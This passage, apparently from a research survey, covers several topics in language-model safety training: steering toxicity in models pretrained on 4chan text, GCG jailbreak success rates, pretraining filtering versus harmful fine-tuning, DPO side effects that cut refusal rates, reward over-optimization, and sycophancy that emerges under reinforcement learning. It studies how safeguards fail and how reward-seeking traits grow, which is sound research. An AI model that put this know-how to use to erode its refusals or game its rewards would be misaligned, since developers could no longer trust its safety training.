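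The treatments sometimes made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering of the 10% model raised its loss by 0.61, so on average the model gave each token a little over half its former probability. A developer would be unlikely to accept that in a product, so the results for weak steering matter more.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 82% against the 10% model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. With only 200 prompts, the 7.5-point gap between the steered models could easily be due to chance.

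### Did entanglement cause the improvement?

These measurements can't show whether 4chan text made toxicity less entangled. Probe accuracy measures how well a classifier can find toxicity in the activations, while entanglement depends on where toxicity lies relative to other features, so accuracy can improve without entanglement changing. In two dimensions, for example, a classifier can distinguish two features perfectly even when the cosine between their directions is 0.8, as long as the activations contain little noise.

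The losses under steering test the toy model's mechanism more directly, but they don't clearly support it. If toxicity overlapped less with other features in the 10% model, moving activations by a given amount should have done less damage there. But medium steering raised the loss by 0.12 in the clean model and 0.23 in the 10% model, and strong steering raised it by 0.28 and 0.61, respectively. This comparison doesn't refute the mechanism either, because the same nominal steering strength may move activations further in one model than in the other.

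A fairer comparison uses settings that leave the two models about equally toxic. On ToxiGen, the 10% model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss was 2.65 rather than 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the 10% model's advantage was much smaller. At a toxicity of about 20, its loss was 2.65 and the clean model's was 2.72. At about 14, the losses were 2.85 and 2.88. So the 10% model offered a better trade-off between toxicity and loss, but how much better depended heavily on the test.

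Other differences between the models would produce an effect in the same direction. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant so that a shortage of it could not explain any harm, but the models with more 4chan text therefore trained for longer. Those models also saw a more varied corpus. A control with the same amount of extra text from a polite forum would have helped to separate the effect of toxicity from that of variety.

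The two sources were also unusually easy to tell apart. Li and colleagues chose C4 and 4chan for their contrast, and the rare features in the toy experiment likewise came from a separate Markov chain. A model may learn that forum posts in a certain style are abusive and web pages are not, and DPO or a prompt might then only have to steer it away from that style. On the real web, toxic passages appear in otherwise ordinary pages. It is an open question whether deliberately keeping those passages in the pretraining data would help as much.

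A more direct test would estimate the directions of toxicity and many other features in the Olmo models, then check whether the cosines between them fall as the share of 4chan text rises. Researchers could calculate these cosines, but they have no full list of a language model's features. Li and colleagues acknowledge that N is hard to estimate outside a toy model, so researchers can't calculate the Welch bound for a real one.

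### Filtering knowledge and filtering behaviour

Arguments for and against filtering often start from the observation that safety training tends to hide a harmful ability without removing it. Li and colleagues conclude that a developer may as well let the model learn about toxicity thoroughly, so that later training can find and suppress it. But Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, conclude that safety has to be part of pretraining from the start.

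Maini and colleagues scored web text for harmfulness with a classifier and used the scores to filter 600 billion tokens. They had a language model rewrite much of the harmful text with explanations and historical context, producing 100 billion tokens. They turned other harmful passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, or into articles with a moral lesson. They also inserted a special tag into harmful passages, and during generation they steered the trained model away from continuations in which that tag was likely.

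Together, these changes reduced the success rate of attacks on their 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%. The result supports shaping pretraining data for safety, but it is not evidence for filtering alone. The tag even relies on an idea close to that of Li and colleagues, that a model can avoid harmful text more easily if it has learned to recognise it.

Filtering alone did less well. O'Brien and colleagues report that Maini's team and Li's both found that models with filtered data and later safety training were sometimes easier to attack through prompts than unfiltered models with the same safety training. The direction of the toy model's prediction therefore has some support from a second team and a somewhat larger model. O'Brien and colleagues then ran their own attacks on models from Maini's team. The filtered versions did not consistently withstand harmful fine-tuning better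 than the unfiltered ones, and long prompts full of harmful examples could still overcome their safeguards.

This looks inconsistent with what O'Brien and colleagues found in their own models, where filtering had a durable effect on dual-use biology. They suggest that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. Knowledge of how to alter a virus is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, so a model that never reads them cannot work it out from the rest, whereas toxicity is a propensity. A model can insult someone without knowing any rare facts, and it can learn the necessary words and attitudes from text that passes any reasonable filter.

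The Olmo results fit this distinction. The model trained only on C4 still scored 41.4 for toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, so it could produce toxic text despite the filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis. Confirming it would require applying both policies to both kinds of content in otherwise identical models, and no one has yet done this.

The two groups also measured different outcomes. Li and colleagues scored toxicity while the treatment was in place, and they tried to defeat it only in the small GCG test. O'Brien and colleagues measured what a model could do after an attacker had retrained it. Resistance to tampering matters most when a company publishes the weights, because anyone can then switch steering off. Without steering, the 10% model's toxicity on ToxiGen would return to 49.5, eight points higher than the clean model's. Li and colleagues did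 not test whether the benefit of SFT or DPO survives further training. Their measure is closer to what users would experience if the model stays on the developer's own servers.

According to Li and colleagues, a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text also made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. The Olmo models got steadily better at labeling ToxiGen statements correctly as the share of 4chan text increased. A developer who wants a model to moderate a forum might therefore keep toxic text for reasons unrelated to entanglement.

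### Do real networks superpose features at all?

The toy model assumes that a crowded network makes unrelated features share space. During 2026, several interpretability researchers questioned how often this happens in large models. Much of their evidence concerns single neurons, many of which seem to respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity does not establish superposition. For instance, a network could give every feature its own direction at right angles to the others, but spread each direction over several neurons.

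In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misinterpreted its best-known examples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of them in an image model called InceptionV1. He attributes the apparent disorder in that model to weak tools and flaws in its architecture. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer easy to interpret. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function if he counts positive and negative activations separately.

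One of his findings is directly relevant to the toy model. He trained versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car. They did not combine unrelated concepts. If language models behave like this, one trained on little toxic text might represent toxicity as part of angry or informal writing in general. More toxic examples would then let a separate representation develop, making toxicity easier to target. Li and colleagues predict the same result, but by a different mechanism.

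Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and other researchers quickly objected to it. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave more systematic evidence from Goodfire. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model, which the model uses selectively for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single dominant role, although some are polysemantic.

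The independent group inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining one prediction of a large model therefore means considering a great many neurons, even if each has a simple job.

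In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to inputs that look unrelated, but it promotes the name "John" in both cases, once for a password-cracking tool and once for the author of a Gospel.

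Most of this dispute is about MLP neurons, which are in the layers that process each token position separately. Li and colleagues instead measured entanglement in the toy model's residual stream, and in Olmo they probed and steered attention heads. Linsefors (2026) makes a similar distinction in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would create too much noise.

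*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a reason to expect interference even if researchers can interpret every feature. Features communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so components that never work together can still have large connections between them. The assumption that features overlap in the residual stream therefore remains plausible, and finding clean neurons would not disprove it.

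In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions the assumption that a feature is a direction. He trained a single steering vector that makes a language model perform four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applies it. He also found two vectors that each steer for one task but, added together, steer for an unrelated third. If steering toxicity worked like this, the cosine between two directions would be a poor guide to side effects, and low entanglement would not guarantee safe steering.

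Hewitt optimised his vectors to behave in this way, and he accepts that some directions may be truly linear. In the Olmo models, each increase in steering strength that Li and colleagues tested lowered toxicity further, on both datasets and with either kind of pretraining data. Over that range, the toxicity direction behaved roughly as we would expect if it were linear.

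## Do simplified accounts of preference training predict its side effects?

In the Olmo experiment, DPO made the models less toxic. But training on pairs of answers also changes the probability of answers that appear in no pair, which can do harm. In one experiment, training a chat model to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate by more than half.

Researchers have tried to explain such side effects with very simple models, including a list of separate scores, a small image classifier, and a second network that replaces human judges. These models have usually predicted the direction of a side effect correctly, but they have predicted its size less reliably. Some have led to remedies that work on real language models.

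### Three answers with separate scores

Suppose a model can give only a few answers to a prompt, and each answer i has its own score zᵢ. Its probability πᵢ is e^zᵢ divided by the sum of e^z over all the answers. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss as

L = −log σ(βm), where m = log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))

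Here π_ref is the frozen copy of the model, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the constant β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The margin m measures how much better the model separates the two answers than the copy does.

Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels, and m depends only on the difference between the two scores. The gradient is therefore

∂L/∂z⁺ = −βσ(−βm)
∂L/∂z⁻ = +βσ(−βm)

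and zero for every other answer. Each training step raises the preferred answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount, and leaves all other scores alone. The factor σ(−βm) starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows, so training slows down once the model separates the pair well.

Suppose a model nearly always refuses a harmful request, but does so curtly. The developer prefers a polite refusal and trains the model on a pair of responses, one polite and one curt, until the polite refusal's score has risen by 2 and the curt refusal's score has fallen by 2.

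| Answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 5% | +2 | 68% |
| Curt refusal | 90% | −2 | 23% |
| Compliance | 5% | 0 | 9% |

The probability of compliance nearly doubled, although no training example included it and its score never changed. The curt refusal lost more probability than the polite one gained, and the difference went to compliance.

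This side effect depends on the starting probabilities and on when training stops. If training moves the two scores by δ in opposite directions, compliance is above its starting level only while π⁺e^δ is less than π⁻, where π⁺ and π⁻ are the starting probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. In the example, compliance peaks at about 10.5% when δ is 1.4, returns to 5% when δ is 2.9, and then keeps falling. If the two refusals had started out equally likely, compliance would have fallen throughout training.

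Real models differ from this one in two ways. In a real model, any particular hundred-token answer has a tiny probability, so changing the probabilities of only two such answers could hardly affect any others. And because this model scores each answer separately, the preferred answer always gains probability, whereas in real DPO runs it often loses some. *3D-Properties* (2024) reports that preferred and rejected answers both gradually become less likely, while answers outside the training data become more likely.

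A slightly larger toy model reproduces part of this. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) trained a small network on eight prompts and eight possible responses. One response was missing from the preference data, and DPO raised its probability from 0.11 to 0.23.

The loss permits such shifts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers and two contradictory judgments, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. A model that splits its probability evenly between A and B minimises the loss, but so does one that puts all of it on C. Where the lost probability goes therefore depends on the network and how it learns.

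### How training on one answer moves another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, developed their account on a small classifier of handwritten digits. Training it on a picture of a 4 also makes it more likely to call a similar-looking 9 a 4. For one small training step on an example u, they write the change in the model's predictions on another input o as

Δ log π(y | o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

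η is the learning rate, and G is the gap between the model's prediction on the training example and the desired output. K measures how strongly a training step on u changes the scores for o, and A converts those changes into changes in log-probabilities. The account assumes that the relative influence of examples on one another stays fairly stable during training. Huang and colleagues later adopted this assumption in their theory of why safeguards fail.

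For SFT, the formula implies that similar answers at first become more likely along with the training answer. As the model fits the training answer, G shrinks, and the similar answers become less likely again because probabilities must add up to 1. An answer to a different training question should keep becoming more likely, since the model also trains on it directly. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one source of hallucinations in which a model answers one question with material from another.

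DPO adds a downward push on the rejected answer. In the three-answer example, this push did not change the score for compliance because the terms for other answers cancelled. In real text, the preferred and rejected answers soon diverge, and after that point the preferred answer has no matching term to cancel the effect of pushing down a rejected token. That push raises the score of every other token in proportion to that other token's current probability.

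Suppose the next token has three options with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the probability of the last one. With a step size of 1, the scores change by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99, and the probabilities become 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The middle token loses about half its probability even though training did not target it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely, which is common when the training pairs come from people or from another model.

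The researchers tested these ideas on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples and, for 500 of the prompts, tracked the probability of many other responses, such as paraphrases, answers to other questions and scrambled sentences. During SFT, these probabilities rose and fell as the account predicts. During DPO, nearly every response they tracked became less likely, while the tokens the model already favoured quickly became more likely. The total log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer rose, on average, from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

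Other teams had already reported the decline under DPO, so the theory explained a known result. It also suggested a new, counterintuitive remedy, which is to first use SFT to train the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT rated its answers better than those of the ordinarily trained model 69% of the time, and Claude 3 did so 60% of the time. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%.

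The changes went in the same direction in language models as in the digit classifier, and the remedy's success supports the proposed mechanism. The theory does not predict how large the improvement should be, and the two judges disagreed about its size. Huang and colleagues' theory implies that if squeezing narrows a model's range of refusals, later training should undo those refusals faster, but their own tests used SFT.

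*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the approach to GRPO, where the training answers change at every iteration, and derives a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the approach to study why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests, but analyses only the first token of the answer to keep the problem manageable.

### Training to refuse, and getting compliance

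Squeezing alone does not explain why probability sometimes moves to an answer with the opposite meaning. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on the last step of a language model's computation. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. Each token has its own vector w, and the token's score is the dot product w·h. The theory ignores the layers that compute h and assumes training can adjust h freely.

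A DPO step that prefers one token to another then moves h in the direction w⁺ − w⁻. This raises the score of any token whose vector points the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that vectors have two coordinates, for denial and emphasis:

- No = (1, 0)
- Never = (1.5, 1)
- Yes = (−1, 0)

Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h along (−0.5, −1). This lowers the score of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 1.75, which widens the gap between them as DPO requires, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5. "Never" expresses denial more strongly than "No", so moving h away from "Never" also moves it away from denial.

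Razin and colleagues call it likelihood displacement when the preferred answers' average log-probability falls while the DPO loss improves. They call the displacement catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse answers. They tested for it in the simplest case by training real models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

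| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The huge drop in the last row does no harm, because a differently written "yes" means the same thing. Harm occurred when the preferred and rejected tokens were similar in meaning.

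Safety training often produces such pairs. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, generated two answers to each request, and used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the training pair consisted of two refusals, one of which a reward model had scored higher. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

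The three-answer example correctly predicts the direction of this result, but partly by luck. Its prediction depends on the rejected refusal being much more likely than the preferred one, and there is no reason to expect that when both come from the same model. The account based on shared vectors does not require this condition.

For answers of several tokens, the theory points to the hidden vectors the model produces along each answer. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors for the preferred answer and H⁻ the sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues score the similarity of a pair as

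CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score should mean more displacement. The full theory weights each product of hidden vectors separately, but the researchers found that these weights were mostly positive in real models and set them all to 1. Because the score simplifies the theory, it had to be tested separately.

They ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets by this score and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. In the groups with low scores, the preferred answers became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the answers and the similarity of their last hidden vectors, failed to identify the harmful pairs.

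For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest values. Training on these pairs prevented the fall in refusals and raised refusal rates more than the usual remedy of adding an SFT term to the loss. The filter worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. Most of the pairs the filter removed had two refusals or two compliant answers, so a cruder rule that drops all such pairs might give much of the same benefit.

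This is strong evidence that a simplified theory identified a real mechanism. The theory predicted which pairs would contribute most to the 41-point drop in Llama's refusals, but not the drop itself. A fall in the preferred answer's probability also doesn't always signal a problem. In summarization experiments, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that quality at first improved as the preferred answers became less likely, and declined only later.

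### A reward model in place of the human

A reward model learns from people's comparisons and is only a proxy for their judgment. A language model that optimizes this proxy too hard can start to produce worse answers with higher scores, which researchers call over-optimization. Measuring it with human judges would require an enormous number of comparisons.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the optimised answers with the gold model.

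They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights. To measure how far either method moves the model's answers from where they started, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new and the original distribution of answers. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers. The gold reward R, measured from its starting level, followed these formulas:

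- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the peak would be at about n = 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1).

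Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the first one correctly predicted new results. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on as many as 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the height of the peak. The amount of training data had a less regular effect.

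The formulas do not explain why the gold reward falls. A natural guess is that the proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise, and that heavy optimization selects for the noise. If both are normally distributed and independent, each further gain in the proxy brings a fixed fraction of that gain in the gold reward:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

The gold reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. It did fall, so this toy explanation is wrong even about the direction of change at high levels of optimization. The proxy's errors must be less regular than simple noise.

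### Does the over-optimization law hold elsewhere?

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether the law would apply. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used DPO and two similar methods to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. Its preference for the models' summaries showed the same rise and fall, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well. When the limits on how far a model could move from its starting point were loose, performance often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

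However, a quadratic curve in d, which is the general form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the law but does not establish which version is right. The size of the effect varied with the model and the method. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the methods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues attribute the decline to the DPO loss not fully constraining the model, so the same shape appeared in a setting where the mechanism may be different.

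Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the original design with newer models and studied the effect of the amount of preference data, the question Gao and colleagues had left open. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They began with a simple theory in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward.

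The best of n such answers is about σ√(2 log n) above the average, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Picking it moves the distribution by a KL divergence K of about log n, so the gain is about σ√(2K). M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't support a gain much larger than σ√(2 log 2M). Ignoring constants, the best achievable gain therefore grows as

√(min(log M, K))

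If reward were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%.

To test how the peak gold reward depends on the amount of data, Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak each time. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) was more clearly a better fit than log M. When the researchers added realistic noise to the labels for the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M).

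The theory explains why returns diminish sharply, but not why over-optimization does damage. In its idealised version, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, and letting the model move further never lowers the expected reward. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, rather than training the model.

There is much less evidence from people. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues cite user studies by Dubois and colleagues as also showing over-optimization, which supports the direction of the law's prediction. But Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training among the tests still to be done. The law has predicted the size of the effect well when another network replaces the human, but nobody has shown that its constants apply to real human judgment. It also describes only the quality the reward is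 meant to track, while traits the reward does not target can grow during the same training.

### Forgetting and the distance from the old model

Preference training can also damage abilities unrelated to its goal. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that the amount of forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task, whatever the training method. If π₀ is the old model and π the new one, their measure is

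E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

where the average is over prompts from the new task. A developer can compute it without testing the old abilities at all.

The researchers first noticed that reinforcement learning damaged a model's other abilities less than SFT did at the same performance on the new task. To find out why, they needed many complete training runs, so they built a toy model. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. In the digit task, a label counts as correct if it and the digit are both even or both odd.

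Many different outputs satisfy the rule. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives probabilities of 60% to "4", 19% to "6", 1% to "0" and 20% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards any even answer and tends to strengthen those the network already gives, so "4" and "6" might rise to about 75% and 24%. SFT could use "0" as the label for every even digit, which would be equally correct but would require a much larger change.

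In the toy model, a quadratic curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and SFT and reinforcement learning runs lay on the same curve. Weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and activation changes explained 52% to 55%. The researchers also calculated the set of correct labels that minimized the KL divergence and used it for SFT. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the KL divergence matters more than the algorithm.

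The language-model experiments used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better, so the toy correctly predicted the direction of the effect. The curve explained 71% of the variation, compared with 96% in the toy. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in their estimates of both quantities, but a cause of forgetting that is absent from the toy could also explain it.

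They also checked why reinforcement learning changes the model less than SFT does. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers and usually lowers the probability of wrong ones. On the science task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like reinforcement learning, while a method that lowered the probability of wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT. The difference therefore came from training on the model's own answers, as the account predicts.

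Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying conditions, that reinforcement learning finds the correct policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀). But the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which leaves a gap in the theory. The two behaved similarly in the toy model, where KL(π ‖ π₀) explained 93% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also say that they cannot explain how a large shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, and that the behaviour of frontier models is unknown.

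The most important missing measurement for safety training is whether the model still refused harmful requests. The benchmarks for forgetting covered only knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's method of keeping a model's outputs close to the original's did preserve refusals, which fits the idea that staying close limits forgetting. But they also mixed in safety examples, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from staying close.

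## Can a selection equation predict what reinforcement learning does to unwanted traits?

Reinforcement learning can weaken old abilities and strengthen habits that nobody rewarded. Suppose a grader checks only whether answers are correct, and correct answers happen to be wordier than wrong ones. Training will then make the model wordier. Unlike reward over-optimization, this can happen even when the reward has no flaw.

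Animal breeders have long known that selecting for one trait can change others. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that an equation biologists use for such changes also holds for language models. The equation is exact, but it can describe a training step only after it has happened. Other researchers have used the same idea to make forecasts, with some success for ordinary behaviours. For reward-seeking, the trait that worries safety researchers most, the main forecast is still a hypothesis.

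### The change in a trait as a covariance

Each pair of a prompt x and an answer a has a score s for the trait. For flattery, s might be 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it does not. The trait level T is the average score, weighted by the probability P(x, a) of each pair.

A training step changes each probability from P to P′. Define the weight of a pair as

ω = P′(x, a) / P(x, a)

so that an answer with a weight of 1.5 has become 50% more likely. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so the average weight under the old probabilities, E[ω], is exactly 1.

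If s′ is the score after the step, the new trait level is E[ωs′]. The change is therefore

ΔT = E[ωs′] − E[s] = (E[ωs] − E[s]) + E[ω(s′ − s)]

Because E[ω] is 1, the bracket equals E[ωs] − E[ω]·E[s], which is the definition of a covariance:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

George Price published this equation for natural selection in 1970. The first term, selection, is positive if the answers that became more likely tend to have the trait. The second term, transmission, measures how the score of the same answer changes. It is zero for a trait that depends only on the text, such as flattery, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. For a trait inside the network, such as the strength of a feature, the same answer can get a different score after the weights change.

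Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step gives each of them a weight of 1.5. The covariance between weight and flattery is 0.2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to 30%. But to get the 1.5, someone had to run the step and look up the new probabilities.

Soubki and colleagues first used the equation on a table of probabilities, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They gave each of the 8,192 pairs a hidden quality z, and the chance of a reward depended only on z. They then assigned the trait to every pair for which

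μ + γz + √(1 − γ²)·ξ > 0

where ξ is random noise, μ sets how common the trait is, and γ sets how closely it goes with quality. The table started with all 16 actions equally likely and went through 2,000 updates of GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning in which a model's answers to one prompt compete with each other.

The trait spread when γ was positive and declined when it was negative, although the reward never depended on it. This was nearly inevitable, because training favours high-quality actions and the researchers had tied the trait to quality. The equation matched the trait's path exactly because it is an identity. In practice, the covariance must be estimated from a sample, because a language model has too many possible answers to list. With at least 64 samples per step, the estimate ended within about half a percentage point of the true trait level, while smaller samples gave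 errors of up to 2.4 points.

### Wrong hints and a small language model

For a test on a real model, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four options. Except in a control run, each prompt included a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

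To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model each of 512 test questions twice, with a hint recommending a different wrong option each time. The sycophancy score is how often the model chose one of these wrong options when the hint recommended it, minus how often it chose that same option when the hint recommended the other. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and a model that always copies them scores 1.

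| Accuracy of hints in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The estimates from the equation, added up over 100 updates, differed from the measured change by less than 0.016 on average in every condition.

Simple reasoning about rewards predicts the direction of these results without the equation. With four options, a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, so copying it can't help. A hint that is right more often helps a model that is still bad at arithmetic. But this reasoning can't explain why two of the runs with 90% accurate hints became sycophantic and the third did not. All three started from the same model and had the same kind of reward, so a forecast made before training could at best have given the probability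 that a run would become sycophantic.

A second experiment came closer to forecasting. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems for 20 updates and tracked 15 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in layer 12. They trained only later layers, which kept each answer's score fixed and the transmission term at zero. Before training, five features correlated with correct answers, five with wrong answers, and five had almost no correlation with correctness. The first group generally became more active, the second less active, and the third stayed near its starting level overall. Most of this change happened within about five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving. The starting correlation therefore indicated the direction of the change but not its size.

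The weights in the Price equation come from the model after the update, so Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting tool and say that a forecast would need further assumptions about how the probabilities and traits change. A developer who saves checkpoints during training can still use it to attribute a rise in a trait to particular steps. Soubki and colleagues also suggest subtracting a multiple of the trait's score from the reward as a remedy, but they did not test this.

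### A forecast from the first step

To forecast, researchers must replace the weights with something they can measure in advance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses the advantage, which GRPO already computes. The advantage is the difference between an answer's reward and its group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Reflection, the company behind the report, used the method while training Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters.

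Suppose a behaviour appears in a share π of the answers, and those answers score g standard deviations above the others. Advantages average zero within a group, so answers with the behaviour have a mean advantage of g(1 − π) and the rest have one of −gπ. Reflection assumes that each batch of training raises the log-weight of a type of answer by

κη × (its share of answers) × (its mean advantage)

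where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. This adds κηgπ(1 − π) for the behaviour and takes away the same amount for everything else. If L is the log-odds of the behaviour, log(π / (1 − π)), then L changes at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg·π(1 − π)

Behaviours with a positive g grow, those with a negative g shrink, and those with a g of zero stay at the level they had after SFT. Reflection measures π and g from a few dozen groups of answers before reinforcement learning starts.

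For illustration, let κη be 0.05 and keep g constant. The equation then gives these shares after 200 batches:

| Share of answers at the start | g | Share after 200 batches |
|---|---|---|
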